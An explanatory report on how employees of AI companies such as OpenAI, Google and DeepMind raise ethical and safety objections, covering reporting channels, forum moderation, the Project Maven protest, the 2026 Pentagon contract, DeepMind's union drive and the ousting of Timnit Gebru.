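# How Researchers Voice Dissent Inside AI Companies, and What Happens to Them

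## How disagreement is voiced inside an AI company

People who build artificial intelligence dissent when they tell their employer, or the outside world, that the company is building or using the technology wrongly. Such dissent became public in 2018, when Google staff protested against a military contract, and has since occurred at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The objectors' demands have ranged from cancelling one contract to slowing down the whole industry. Some of them changed a decision, while others resigned or lost their jobs in circumstances that they and the company describe very differently.

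Two groups of ethics-focused researchers do much of the objecting. One works on harm that AI causes now, such as outputs that treat some groups of people worse than others. Its best-known member is Timnit Gebru, who left Google's AI ethics team in 2020 in a dispute over a research paper. The other works on catastrophic risk, above all the chance that people lose control of very capable systems. OpenAI suited this group because it began as a nonprofit laboratory devoted to building such systems safely. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a column from June 2024, describes a pattern common to both groups. A company hires idealists to build safeguards, its enthusiasm and funding for the work decline, some of the idealists speak out, and the company dissolves the team and says its work is everyone's responsibility. One columnist is generalising here from a handful of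 firms, and he adds that events at Google went a little differently.

Their bargaining positions may differ too. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that top machine-learning researchers are so scarce that some command pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars. This gives them leverage over executives. Someone hired to criticise the company's products, and not needed to build its next model, probably has less. Formally, though, both groups use the same channels. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) lists biased outputs and emerging risks from new capabilities together under "AI Safety Concerns".

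### The channels

The smallest audience for a concern is a single manager. OpenAI encourages staff to have these ordinary conversations because, it says, judging a safety concern takes a lot of context. A manager can stop a concern from going further by not passing it on. Employees who speak up also risk subtle penalties that are hard to prove, such as a worse review or a duller project. Staff who distrust that route can go to OpenAI's Compliance team or use an anonymous "Integrity Line", which OpenAI opened in April 2024. Compliance then checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation, so an employee can follow the whole process and learn only that the right people made the decision.

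AIWI, a campaign group for whistleblowers in AI, warns that internal policies usually give staff no legally enforceable rights. It also cites research in which people who reported internally made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This is weaker evidence that internal reporting is dangerous than it seems, because if most people who report start inside the company, they would make up most of the cases even if each faced little risk.

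A researcher can object to a plan by commenting in the margin of the planning document. Everyone with access can read the comment, perhaps a dozen colleagues or a few hundred. The document's owner can mark the comment as resolved or remove some readers' access. The comment shows the researcher's name and the date, which exposes the researcher but may later prove that somebody gave a warning.

A staff forum, such as a mailing list or Slack channel, can have thousands of readers. The company's administrators can delete a post, lock the thread or close the forum. Employees who post there risk a reprimand, and also publicity they didn't choose, because any reader can copy the messages and share them outside the company. Lovely (2026) based an account of OpenAI's internal politics, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, on a set of such messages.

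A closed mailing list or an encrypted group chat may have far fewer readers, but some of them may work elsewhere, and the company cannot shut down a chat that runs on private phones. It can still punish people for using it. OpenAI lists the unauthorised use of "alternative communication channels" among its examples of security misconduct. In September 2026 its security staff asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The staff saw that some of the three had set the Signal app to erase their chats with an outside researcher. A week later OpenAI fired all three, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. Disappearing messages protect nervous speakers from exposure, but they look like destroyed evidence to an investigator. The danger of using a channel therefore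 depends at least as much on whether the company controls it as on how many people read it.

Disagreement voiced to an outside evaluator reaches a few specialists, on terms the company sets. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risk of humans losing control of AI, has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as "model architectures" (the internal designs of its models), which it thought too likely to leak. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Employees face a risk because consultation can be hard to tell from disclosure. Tomek Korbak, one of the three people OpenAI dismissed, said the company had faulted him for dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels".

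Researchers can take concerns to regulators and legislators, who are outside the company's control. OpenAI tells staff that they may report to bodies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, or California's attorney general without telling the company first. Those who report may still be punished for it, and may have to prove the retaliation before they get any remedy.

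Dissent voiced through the press is public and can't be taken back. OpenAI counts media leaks as misconduct. It tells staff in the European Union that the law there protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, for instance when danger is imminent or when an earlier report led to no action. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a wider right to warn, and OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). Signed posts on social media are a milder form of going public, and Curi describes the companies' rules on them as largely freewheeling. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi recounts that Korbak once posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to write it.

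### How a company can limit dissent

A company has several ways of narrowing these channels, and each has an honest use.

| Means | Purpose a company can defend | What it can do to dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation of staff forums | Stopping harassment, keeping a work tool usable | Removes the post or its audience |
| Publication review, the approval of research papers before release | Catching errors, private data and trade secrets | Delays or blocks an unwelcome finding |
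| Narrower access to information | Preventing theft and leaks | Leaves critics without facts to support an objection |
| Dissolving a team | Ending duplication, moving safety work into product groups | Scatters people who would have objected together |
| Exit contracts | Protecting secrets, settling a dispute | Silences former staff who know the company well |
| Dismissal | Removing someone who broke a serious rule | Ends the critic's access and warns everyone who stays |

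The defences in the middle column sometimes deserve to be taken at face value. OpenAI distinguishes raising a concern from revealing a trade secret, and cites US national security as a reason to forbid the latter except in legally protected reports. Few people would want the design of a powerful model to leak. But secrecy justifies some of these measures much better than others. A confidentiality agreement protects secrets, but a non-disparagement agreement, in which a person promises not to criticise the company, also covers opinions that reveal no secret, so security is a poor reason for it.

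For the rest, one act can serve both purposes, and a single case rarely shows which one motivated the company. It helps to know whether the rule was written down beforehand, whether the company also enforced it against people who praised its decisions, and whether it left the critic another way to raise the same concern.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

An unhappy employee can object or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman compared these responses in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He called leaving a firm, a party or a shop "exit", and trying to change an organisation's course by objecting from within "voice". Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at once, which gives their objections time to work.

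Hirschman argued that easy exit can weaken voice. When a public school declines, the parents who care most about quality are often the first to move their children to a private one, so the school loses the people who would have complained most effectively. Similarly, if the most alarmed researcher on an AI team leaves for a rival laboratory, the team could hear fewer objections.

Yet a researcher who could easily get a job at a rival has less to fear from dismissal, and executives have more reason to listen to them. Hirschman also accepted that a credible threat to leave is part of what makes voice effective, though the threat works only while the person stays.

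Scholars have debated *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* for half a century. One recent contribution, *Taking Voice Seriously*, proposes that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, but not in the cases between. The article is about public goods, so applying it to companies is an analogy, but many AI staff do seem to be in that middle position. They can leave, but they would forfeit their unvested shares, which are company stock they earn only by staying.

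### A worked example: whether to speak

All the numbers in this example are invented. An engineer believes that her company is about to release a model without a test it needs. She would pay $500,000 to have the release postponed. Losing her job would cost her $1 million in unvested shares and $200,000 in lost pay while she looks for work, for a total of $1.2 million.

A researcher deciding whether to object alone estimates a 2% chance of changing the decision and a 10% chance of losing her job. She values changing the decision at $500,000 and would lose $1,200,000 if she were fired. Her expected gain is $10,000 (0.02 × $500,000) and her expected loss is $120,000 (0.10 × $1,200,000), so she keeps quiet. She would do the same if she valued changing the decision ten times as much, because her expected gain of $100,000 would still be smaller than her expected loss.

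Now suppose 1,000 people, including her, sign one letter. The chance of changing the decision rises to 30%. The company could not run if it lost all 1,000, so it fires only five, and the average signer's risk of being fired drops to 0.5%.

| Invented case | Chance of changing the decision | Expected gain | Chance of losing the job | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She speaks alone | 2% | $10,000 | 10% | $120,000 |
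| Alone, but scarce: a rival would replace her shares | 5% | $25,000 | 10% | $20,000 |
| One of 1,000 signers, counting the letter's whole effect | 30% | $150,000 | 0.5% | $6,000 |
| One of 1,000 signers, counting one signature's share | 0.03% | $150 | 0.5% | $6,000 |
| One of 20 organisers, if all five dismissals fall on them | 30% | $150,000 | 25% | $300,000 |

Signing alongside many others is safer, but a letter with 1,000 names would have about as much effect with 999, so an engineer who counts only what her own signature adds still has no reason to sign. Organisers can get round this by pledging to publish the letter only once 1,000 people have signed, which makes every name necessary. Hirschman pointed to another solution in a later essay on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He had treated the time, effort and perhaps money that voice requires as a burden, and came to think he had underrated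 cases where the burden becomes a benefit because people value taking part.

The last row is the grim one, because a company that can identify the 20 people who wrote the letter does not have to threaten 1,000.

More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a July 2026 petition for "pacing" the development of the most advanced systems. OpenAI employees accounted for 394 of the signatures, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by the three dismissed researchers Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni. Wang guessed that the signers made up 8 to 10% of all staff at the leading laboratories.

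### Silence, chilling effects and pretext

When many employees do the engineer's first sum and, like her, decide to stay quiet, information about potential problems is widely withheld by the people who have it. Morrison and Milliken (2000) named this pattern in *Organizational silence*. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of their work, traces it to shared beliefs that speaking up is dangerous, futile or both, which correspond to the two probabilities in the engineer's sum. These beliefs can be wrong. For example, when a critic misses a promotion, colleagues may connect the two events and spread the story until people believe that critics suffer, even if the reason was unclear. Managers who hear no objections may then assume that employees agree.

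A chilling effect, more narrowly, is silence among people who were not punished themselves but saw or heard of someone who was. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned in its *Policy Statement for Nuclear Employees Raising Safety Concerns Without Fear of Retaliation* (1996) that the mere perception of retaliation among fellow workers can produce one. Workers can fear retaliation even when investigators find no violation. In 2000, the commission finished an investigation at a research reactor known as MURR. It identified no violation of its requirements but confirmed that staff were reluctant to raise safety concerns with management for fear of retaliation.

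A pretext is a stated reason for a dismissal that conceals the real one. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni, the third of the researchers OpenAI fired, called the dismissals "pretextual" and that OpenAI denies this. Proof that an employee broke a rule would not refute the charge, because a company might enforce the rule only against its critics. A dismissal soon after a criticism would not prove the charge either, since critics also break rules. Meanwhile, colleagues will decide what to say at work based on what they believe happened. That is one practical reason the US nuclear regulator demands that employers have legitimate grounds for any action against staff who raised concerns, and that they make those grounds clear to everyone else.

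### Safety culture

The nuclear industry worries about silence because it can hide dangers. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in their 1986 review of the Chernobyl reactor accident. Other writers used the term without agreeing on its meaning, so the advisers defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues receive the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". It has two parts, the framework of policies and resources that managers provide and the way staff respond to it. The advisers wanted staff to have a questioning attitude. In an AI company, safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that decide whether people warn of danger and whether anyone hears and acts on their warnings.

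The advisers expected every organisation to reply "But this is what we do already", so they asked for tangible signs, such as how managers treat staff who worry about a delay that safety requires, and whether people stop and think when something unforeseen happens. They also thought managers must discipline gross negligence, but never in a way that encourages people to hide errors. By this standard, a reporting hotline is evidence only about the framework and shows little about whether staff trust it.

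The comparison is limited because reactor operators know fairly well what an accident looks like and answer to a licensing authority that can punish retaliation, while AI companies have much less of that knowledge and oversight.

### What the evidence can prove

Leaked messages, if genuine, prove what somebody wrote and when, but not what the leaker left out or what people said in person. Statements by the parties prove only what each side claims. These include the letter from the three researchers and the internal memo that OpenAI gave to reporters, in which an unnamed research leader denied that the company fires people for raising concerns. A written policy proves what a company promised on a given date. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), a nonprofit's comparison of companies' reporting channels, draws partly on the companies' own survey answers,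 so some of its evidence is also only what the companies claim.

Official documents carry more weight, but a claim isn't established just because it appears in one. Grassley (2024), a US senator, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about "illegally restrictive" non-disclosure agreements, relaying what whistleblowers had alleged to the SEC. His letter is good evidence that they complained but no evidence that they were right. The finding about the MURR reactor is stronger evidence because it came from an investigation. The same distinction applies in court documents, between what a party pleads and what a judge or jury finds.

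All of these records over-represent quarrels. An objection that a manager acted on seldom becomes public, and even unheeded ones can take years to surface. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) disclosed only in November 2026 that some OpenAI staff had raised security concerns internally before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The known cases therefore can't show how often speaking up succeeds, or how often it leads to someone losing their job.

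## Google's protest over military AI and the rules for its internal forums

The best-known case of AI workers changing their employer's course happened at Google in 2018, over Project Maven, a Pentagon pilot programme that used AI to interpret drone video. Google said its part of the work was "non-offensive". The New York Times noted, in an extract reposted by the Washington defence think tank CNAS, that the same analysis could improve the targeting of drone strikes. Both descriptions could be true, since software that identifies objects in video may help people aim weapons without firing them itself.

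### The Maven letter

News of the contract spread through an internal mailing list early in 2018. Staff raised it at a companywide meeting, where Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, defended the deal, according to another Times extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*.

A group of employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for war. They argued that Microsoft's and Amazon's participation made the work no less risky for Google, whose motto was "Don't Be Evil" and whose products reached billions of people (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018).

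More than 3,100 employees had signed by early April. A Google spokesman said most of them signed before the company could explain the project. That may be right, but the count later passed 4,000 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018), so hundreds signed after they could have heard its explanation.

In May, Gizmodo reported that more than a dozen employees had resigned over Maven. Peter Asaro, an academic critic of autonomous weapons, and other researchers took up their case. In an open letter that Fortune (2018) quoted, the researchers warned of "a dangerous alliance" between an industry that holds personal data from around the world and one country's military.

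The journalist Beatrice Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google's leaders resisted at first and then decided not to renew the contract. On 7 June 2018 the company published its AI Principles, in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Casilli (2018), who had been among the first to sign the researchers' letter, pointed out in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* that Google still intended to work with the military.

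The employees got less than they had asked for. Google let the Maven contract expire instead of cancelling it, and it ruled out developing AI for weapons but kept the option of working for the military.

The staff letter, the resignations, the pressure from academics and the press coverage all came within a few months, so it is hard to say which of them led to the outcome. A DeepMind researcher later told Nolan, in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026), that staff leverage had never been very direct. The researcher said employees point out a problem and make a controversial project more trouble than it is worth. If that's how it works, the letter succeeded partly because people outside Google read it.

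### Why Google's forums made organising cheap

Google had given its staff unusually good ways to reach each other. It had thousands of internal message boards, which Business Insider describes as email lists about a topic or group. An employee moderated each one in addition to their regular job. On Memegen, an internal image board, people posted captioned pictures. At the weekly all-hands meetings, called TGIF, they could question executives in front of their colleagues.

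In most companies, employees who want to start a petition have to find sympathisers one at a time, and anyone they approach might tell a manager. At Google, one message to the right mailing list reached people who already cared about the subject. Readers could see from the replies how many others agreed, and employees see less risk in protesting when they expect others to join them. They could also quickly put a question to executives at TGIF, the company-wide meeting, where everyone would see if an executive dodged it.

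Management also rewarded the habit. Fortune (2019) observed that in many instances Google had done exactly what its workers wanted. In its examples, Google ended the Pentagon project, fired a conservative champion of men's rights, and closed an AI ethics council that included the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Staff with other politics could conclude from these examples that the forums amplified one side. Pichai acknowledged the problem in 2017, during the uproar over a memo about women in technology by the engineer James Damore, whom Google fired. He wrote that people must feel free to express dissent and promised a TGIF meeting about it, according to the WIRED feature excerpted in Boing Boing's *Deep look at the Googler Uprising, drawing on insider interviews* (2019).

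These forums were risky for critics because Google ran them and could see who had posted what. Leaks increased the risk. A reporter at 404 Media redrew a Memegen picture from scratch before publishing it, in case the original helped managers identify the source. The reporter had heard that Memegen had led to firings, but couldn't confirm it.

### The community guidelines of August 2019

On 23 August 2019 Google published new rules for conversation at work. Google explained that sharing ideas helps build community but that "disrupting the workday to have a raging debate over politics" does not (Morris, *Google Cracks Down on Internal Political Debates*, 2019). It also warned employees that it would hold them responsible for what they said at the office (Bloomberg Law, *Google Doesn’t Want Staff Debating Politics at Work Anymore*, 2019).

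Google added a "community management team" to teach people the guidelines and help the employees who looked after each list enforce them. It also added a button that let anyone flag a post as inappropriate or confidential. A spokesperson told Business Insider that violations had no set consequences. According to Personnel Today's *Google releases strict guidelines on employee communications*, the moderators could take "other actions as appropriate" against people who broke the rules seriously or repeatedly.

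Google had reasons to want calmer forums. Staff had walked out the previous year over its treatment of women, and a former employee had accused it of firing him for conservative views. The rules also allowed criticism of the company, at least on paper, because Google told staff they were free to "respectfully question and debate the company's activities".

The rules are hard to apply to a dispute like Maven, which is about both the company's activities and politics. An employee who writes that Google should not be in the business of war could reasonably claim the protection given to debate about the company's activities, and a moderator could just as reasonably classify the post as political. SHRM's *Google Clamps Down on 'Disruptive' Employee Workplace Discussions* (2019), from a professional body for personnel managers, summarised the forbidden conversations as "disruptive and divisive",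 which would cover most arguments about a military contract.

In another rule, quoted by HR Dive, Google warned against "false or misleading statements about Google's products or business". The employees who wrote the Maven letter had referred to "potentially lethal outcomes" from work that Google called non-offensive. They might have struggled to show that this claim wasn't misleading, because Google knew the details of the contract and they didn't. Even if moderators never applied the rule to such claims, a cautious employee might well have kept quiet.

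Closing whole forums may have mattered more than the wording of the guidelines, because it removed the audience for every later post. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune in 2026 that Google had learned from the affair and begun to "crack down on internal communication". She said it had shut down the internal social network and many of the mailing lists. This is one former employee's account and gives no dates, and since she had resigned, she may have learned of the closures second-hand. Google did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

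### The dismissals of 2019 and 2024

In November 2019, three months after issuing the guidelines, Google fired four employees who had taken part in staff activism. It told other staff that the four had repeatedly broken data-security rules by searching for and sharing documents outside the scope of their jobs. The four said Google was punishing them for organising.

In December 2020 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces workers' right to act together over their conditions, issued a complaint accusing Google of unlawfully monitoring and dismissing employees. Google said it was confident in its decisions. Officials had found the accusation worth pursuing, but a judge still had to test it. Document access is an especially awkward reason to dismiss someone at a company known for its openness, because many employees who had organised nothing had probably also opened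 files they didn't strictly need.

In April 2024 employees protested much more visibly, holding sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California against Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with the Israeli government. In the next large round of dismissals, Google fired 28 people at first and about 50 in all, saying they had disrupted the workplace. The organisers replied that some of those fired had only been standing nearby, and dismissed workers again went to the labour board.

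These firings drew at least one person into the protest. Sofia Liguori was a research engineer in London at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, where she worked on routing power through electrical grids. She says in HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* that she learned about Nimbus because Google had fired the American protesters. Nobody in the London office was organising yet, so she bought a hoodie supporting Palestine and wore it to work, unsure what else she could do.

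In May 2024 nearly 200 other DeepMind staff, about 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter asking its leaders to end its ties with military organisations. Liguori, meanwhile, considered not returning from maternity leave. A colleague who was leaving for ethical reasons put her in touch with a union effort inside DeepMind and with the campaign group No Tech for Apartheid, and Liguori stayed another year to organise.

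### The end of the weapons pledge

Google continued to sell to the military under its 2018 principles, which allowed such sales. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, according to a timeline in The Next Web. In February 2025 it removed the passage ruling out weapons and surveillance from the principles. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, explained the change in a blog post he co-wrote, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

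The pledge had been the Maven protesters' longest-lasting gain, and Google could drop it because it was a company policy that no outside body enforced. Google's military work then grew quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that runs on Google's Gemini chatbot, and in March 2026 Google supplied AI agents for the department's three million staff on unclassified systems.

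### The classified contract of 2026

By April 2026 Google was negotiating to put Gemini on classified networks. On 27 April more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse. They argued that Google cannot see how its models are used on a network it cannot access. The organisers told AFP that Google had proposed contract language against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to allow "all lawful uses". They considered Google's safeguards unenforceable anyway, because Pentagon policy forbids outsiders to impose controls on its AI systems, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026).

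The two sides signed at four o'clock that afternoon, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). Google described the agreement as an amendment to an existing contract. The agreement says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Fortune that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The agreement also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

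Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, responded in a memo to staff the next day. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) quotes the memo: "We have proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days." Walker agreed that current AI is unsuited to domestic mass surveillance or to weapons without human oversight, but he did not confirm that the contract existed.

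Some DeepMind researchers made their criticism public under their own names. Alex Turner posted on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, and called its terms "shameful". Andreas Kirsch, also on X, wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to be a senior research scientist at the company. Liguori stopped working by using up her sick leave and holiday, which she called a personal sick-out.

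### A union drive in London

On 5 May 2026, DeepMind staff in London asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. They wanted Google to end the US and Israeli militaries' use of its AI, restore its weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The CWU said that 98% of voters had backed the bid, but only its own members at DeepMind had voted, so the figure is weak evidence of opinion across the laboratory. Google pointed out that there had been no general vote.

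Two weeks later Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily for collective bargaining on pay, hours and holiday, but offered to meet them through Acas, Britain's public mediation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). In the union's view, the talks went badly. John Chadfield, a CWU officer, said management had handed the matter to personnel staff, who treated it as "box-ticking". On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the state body that can order a ballot on recognition. Google replied that it had listened to employees on both sides and acted in good faith, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing WIRED.

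Even if staff win that ballot, the union might not be able to negotiate over the issue that started the campaign. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a sympathetic account from 1 December, reports management's legal argument that a union could negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the laboratory takes. If Google is right, staff would gain a recognised union but no right to bargain over weapons. Steinhorn's sources place their hopes instead in DeepMind's fear of losing researchers it can't easily replace.

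Google has been more accommodating where the law gave it less choice. In November 2026 it agreed to let another union, Prospect, hold meetings in its British offices and contact staff there. Google said it was complying with new legislation, according to ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. The agreement covers about 7,000 people but excludes DeepMind.

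Liguori had resigned by then. In October she sent colleagues a farewell letter urging them to "stay human". She said in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) that she could not keep working for a company that was going to help kill people. Google rejects the premise that its technology is used to harm civilians. Liguori thought petitions had not been enough and that staff should have gone on strike.

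### Did moderation silence dissent or move it?

Google's control of its forums may have silenced people over these eight years. The signature counts are consistent with that: the 2026 letter had about 1,000 by early May, compared with more than 4,000 for the Maven letter. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues did not know about the letter and many did not know about the contract, because Google had never clearly told staff about it. In 2018, that kind of news had circulated on a mailing list.

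But a petition would probably have been weaker in 2026 even on the old forums. Current and former employees told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had reduced their bargaining power. Google's competitors OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused them, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Google's executives could therefore point to a penalty for refusing that the company had not faced over Maven. Without counts of deleted posts, or of objections on the lists before and after 2019, the effect of the forum rules cannot be separated from these other causes.

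Dissent did appear in unions, campaign groups and the press, but the timing makes it doubtful that moderation pushed it there. The request for union recognition came eight days after the Pentagon deal and almost seven years after the community guidelines. Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign*, which sides with the staff, attributes the request to the failure of the petition, saying that the leverage of 2018 no longer worked. That can't be the whole explanation, since Liguori had joined the union effort well before the 2026 letter.

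The internal forums also remained active. When Liguori resigned, she revealed that DeepMind's British contracts contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date, so in principle she could never criticise Google. Dozens of employees then debated the clause on an internal platform, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of a Washington Post investigation. Some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*, which draws on the same investigation, reports that Google assured staff it would not enforce the clause against former employees and changed the contracts of new recruits. Staff still wanted the clause removed from existing contracts, because Google could withdraw its assurance more easily than a contract term.

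In this case, a resignation, a BBC interview and an argument on a company forum together led Google to drop a contract clause within weeks. That is a much smaller concession than giving up a Pentagon deal, so the episode doesn't show that the forums have as much influence as they once did. But it is some evidence that moderation had not ended open criticism at work.

Tighter forum rules plausibly had the most effect on employees with no settled view. Committed critics can find a union organiser or a reporter, as Liguori did. A colleague who has never thought about military work might have come across the argument on a mailing list in 2018, but would be much less likely to go to a union meeting to hear it.

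## The removal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell from Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, about a dozen people who studied the social harm AI can do. Criticism was their job, whereas the engineers who protested against Project Maven criticised Google on top of their ordinary work. Gebru's employment ended on 2 December 2020, during a dispute over a research paper. Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021, saying she had taken confidential files.

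### From submission to removal

*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) gives the most detailed account of the dispute, though it relies largely on Gebru's memory and notes for the private meetings. In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 colleagues had met, without inviting their team, to discuss the future of large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to generate text. The subject mattered commercially because Google's search engine already used one such model, BERT. The same month Gebru began planning a paper on the models' risks with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Mitchell, three more members of the Google team and a graduate student joined them.

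Google's managers knew about the paper early. Gebru told Jeff Dean, the head of research, about the draft in October, when he wrote her annual review. He replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". She also told the communications department. By this account, the paper passed Google's internal review. The authors submitted it to an academic conference on fairness and technology.

Dean later described that review differently in an email to staff, which Platformer reproduced in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that it was then "approved for submission and submitted" before the reviewers had responded. Both sides therefore agree that somebody at Google approved the paper, but Dean objected that the approval came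 too soon.

About a week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, told Gebru in a meeting to retract the paper by 27 November or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues. Gebru wrote to colleagues that she had received the invitation at around two that afternoon for a meeting at half past four, and that nobody would tell her what it was about. She recalls that Kacholia said product leaders and others had found the paper unacceptable but was vague about why.

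On Thanksgiving Day, 26 November, Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her a document listing the paper's faults. Kacholia had told him not to send her the document. The next day Gebru sent Kacholia a six-page reply asking how the authors could revise the paper. She called it "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google" because she still didn't know who her critics were. On Monday 30 November Kacholia asked her to confirm that the authors would either withdraw the paper or remove Google's name from it.

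On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. If Google refused, she would leave once she'd had time to make sure her team could cope. In the other, to an internal mailing list called Brain Women and Allies, she complained about her treatment.

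The following night Gebru, who was on holiday in Texas, got a message from one of her staff asking whether she had resigned. She then found an email from Kacholia, who had rejected the deal and ended Gebru's employment.

### Why one side says "fired" and the other "resignation accepted"

Google's position is that Gebru resigned. Dean told staff she had said she would "leave Google and work on an end date" if the company did not meet her demands. Google did not meet them and said it accepted her decision to leave.

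Gebru says she never offered to resign, and VentureBeat reported her complaint that Google had told her staff she had. She said on Twitter that she had asked to negotiate "a last date" after her holiday. By her account, she warned that she might leave on a date still to be agreed, and Google responded by dismissing her immediately.

Kacholia's email supports Gebru on the timing. She wrote that the employment should end "faster than your email reflects", so she knew that Gebru hadn't proposed to leave that day. According to Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, Kacholia cited Gebru's message to the mailing list as the reason for the hurry. Gebru was the first to raise leaving, and a manager is entitled to refuse an ultimatum. But people who threaten to leave sometimes stay when they are refused, and Google didn't give her that chance, so "fired" is closer than "resignation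 accepted" to what it did on 2 December.

### What the paper argued

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* reviews earlier research to ask whether language models can be too big. It contains no new experiments. Mitchell thought the paper was worthwhile but expected readers to find it boring. The version that Bender, Gebru and colleagues published in March 2021 makes five main claims.

The most disputed claim in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is that training large models uses a great deal of energy, and that the people who suffer the environmental damage are seldom those who benefit. The paper cites an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. It also raises the question of whether residents of the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, should bear the environmental harm of English-language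 models when nobody is building similar ones for Dhivehi, their language.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that a large collection of text is not necessarily representative. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2 by following links posted on Reddit, and a survey had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Filtering can make the bias worse. The makers of one data set removed every page that contained any of about 400 words, mostly related to sex, which would also have removed many pages written by and for gay and transgender people. A model trained on such text can repeat its prejudices, and keep repeating them after social attitudes have changed.

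Many of these collections are too big to document afterwards, so people harmed by their contents have no recourse. The paper's remedy is to budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as the budget covers.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also warned that research effort might be wasted. Researchers were working hard to raise models' scores on tests of language understanding. The paper argued that the models did well by manipulating the form of language without access to its meaning, so higher scores might not bring real understanding any closer.

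Finally, people readily find meaning in fluent text, even when a model has only imitated patterns of words, as a parrot would. This makes the models useful for spreading misinformation and their mistakes easy to believe. One example in the draft was a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic in 2017. Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", which led to his arrest.

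### Dean's objections

Dean wrote that the paper discussed the environmental cost of large models but disregarded later research showing much greater efficiency, and that it raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing it. According to Gebru, the document that Bengio read aloud went further, with complaints that the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak, and a claim that Google had engineered all its own uses of the technology to avoid the problems described.

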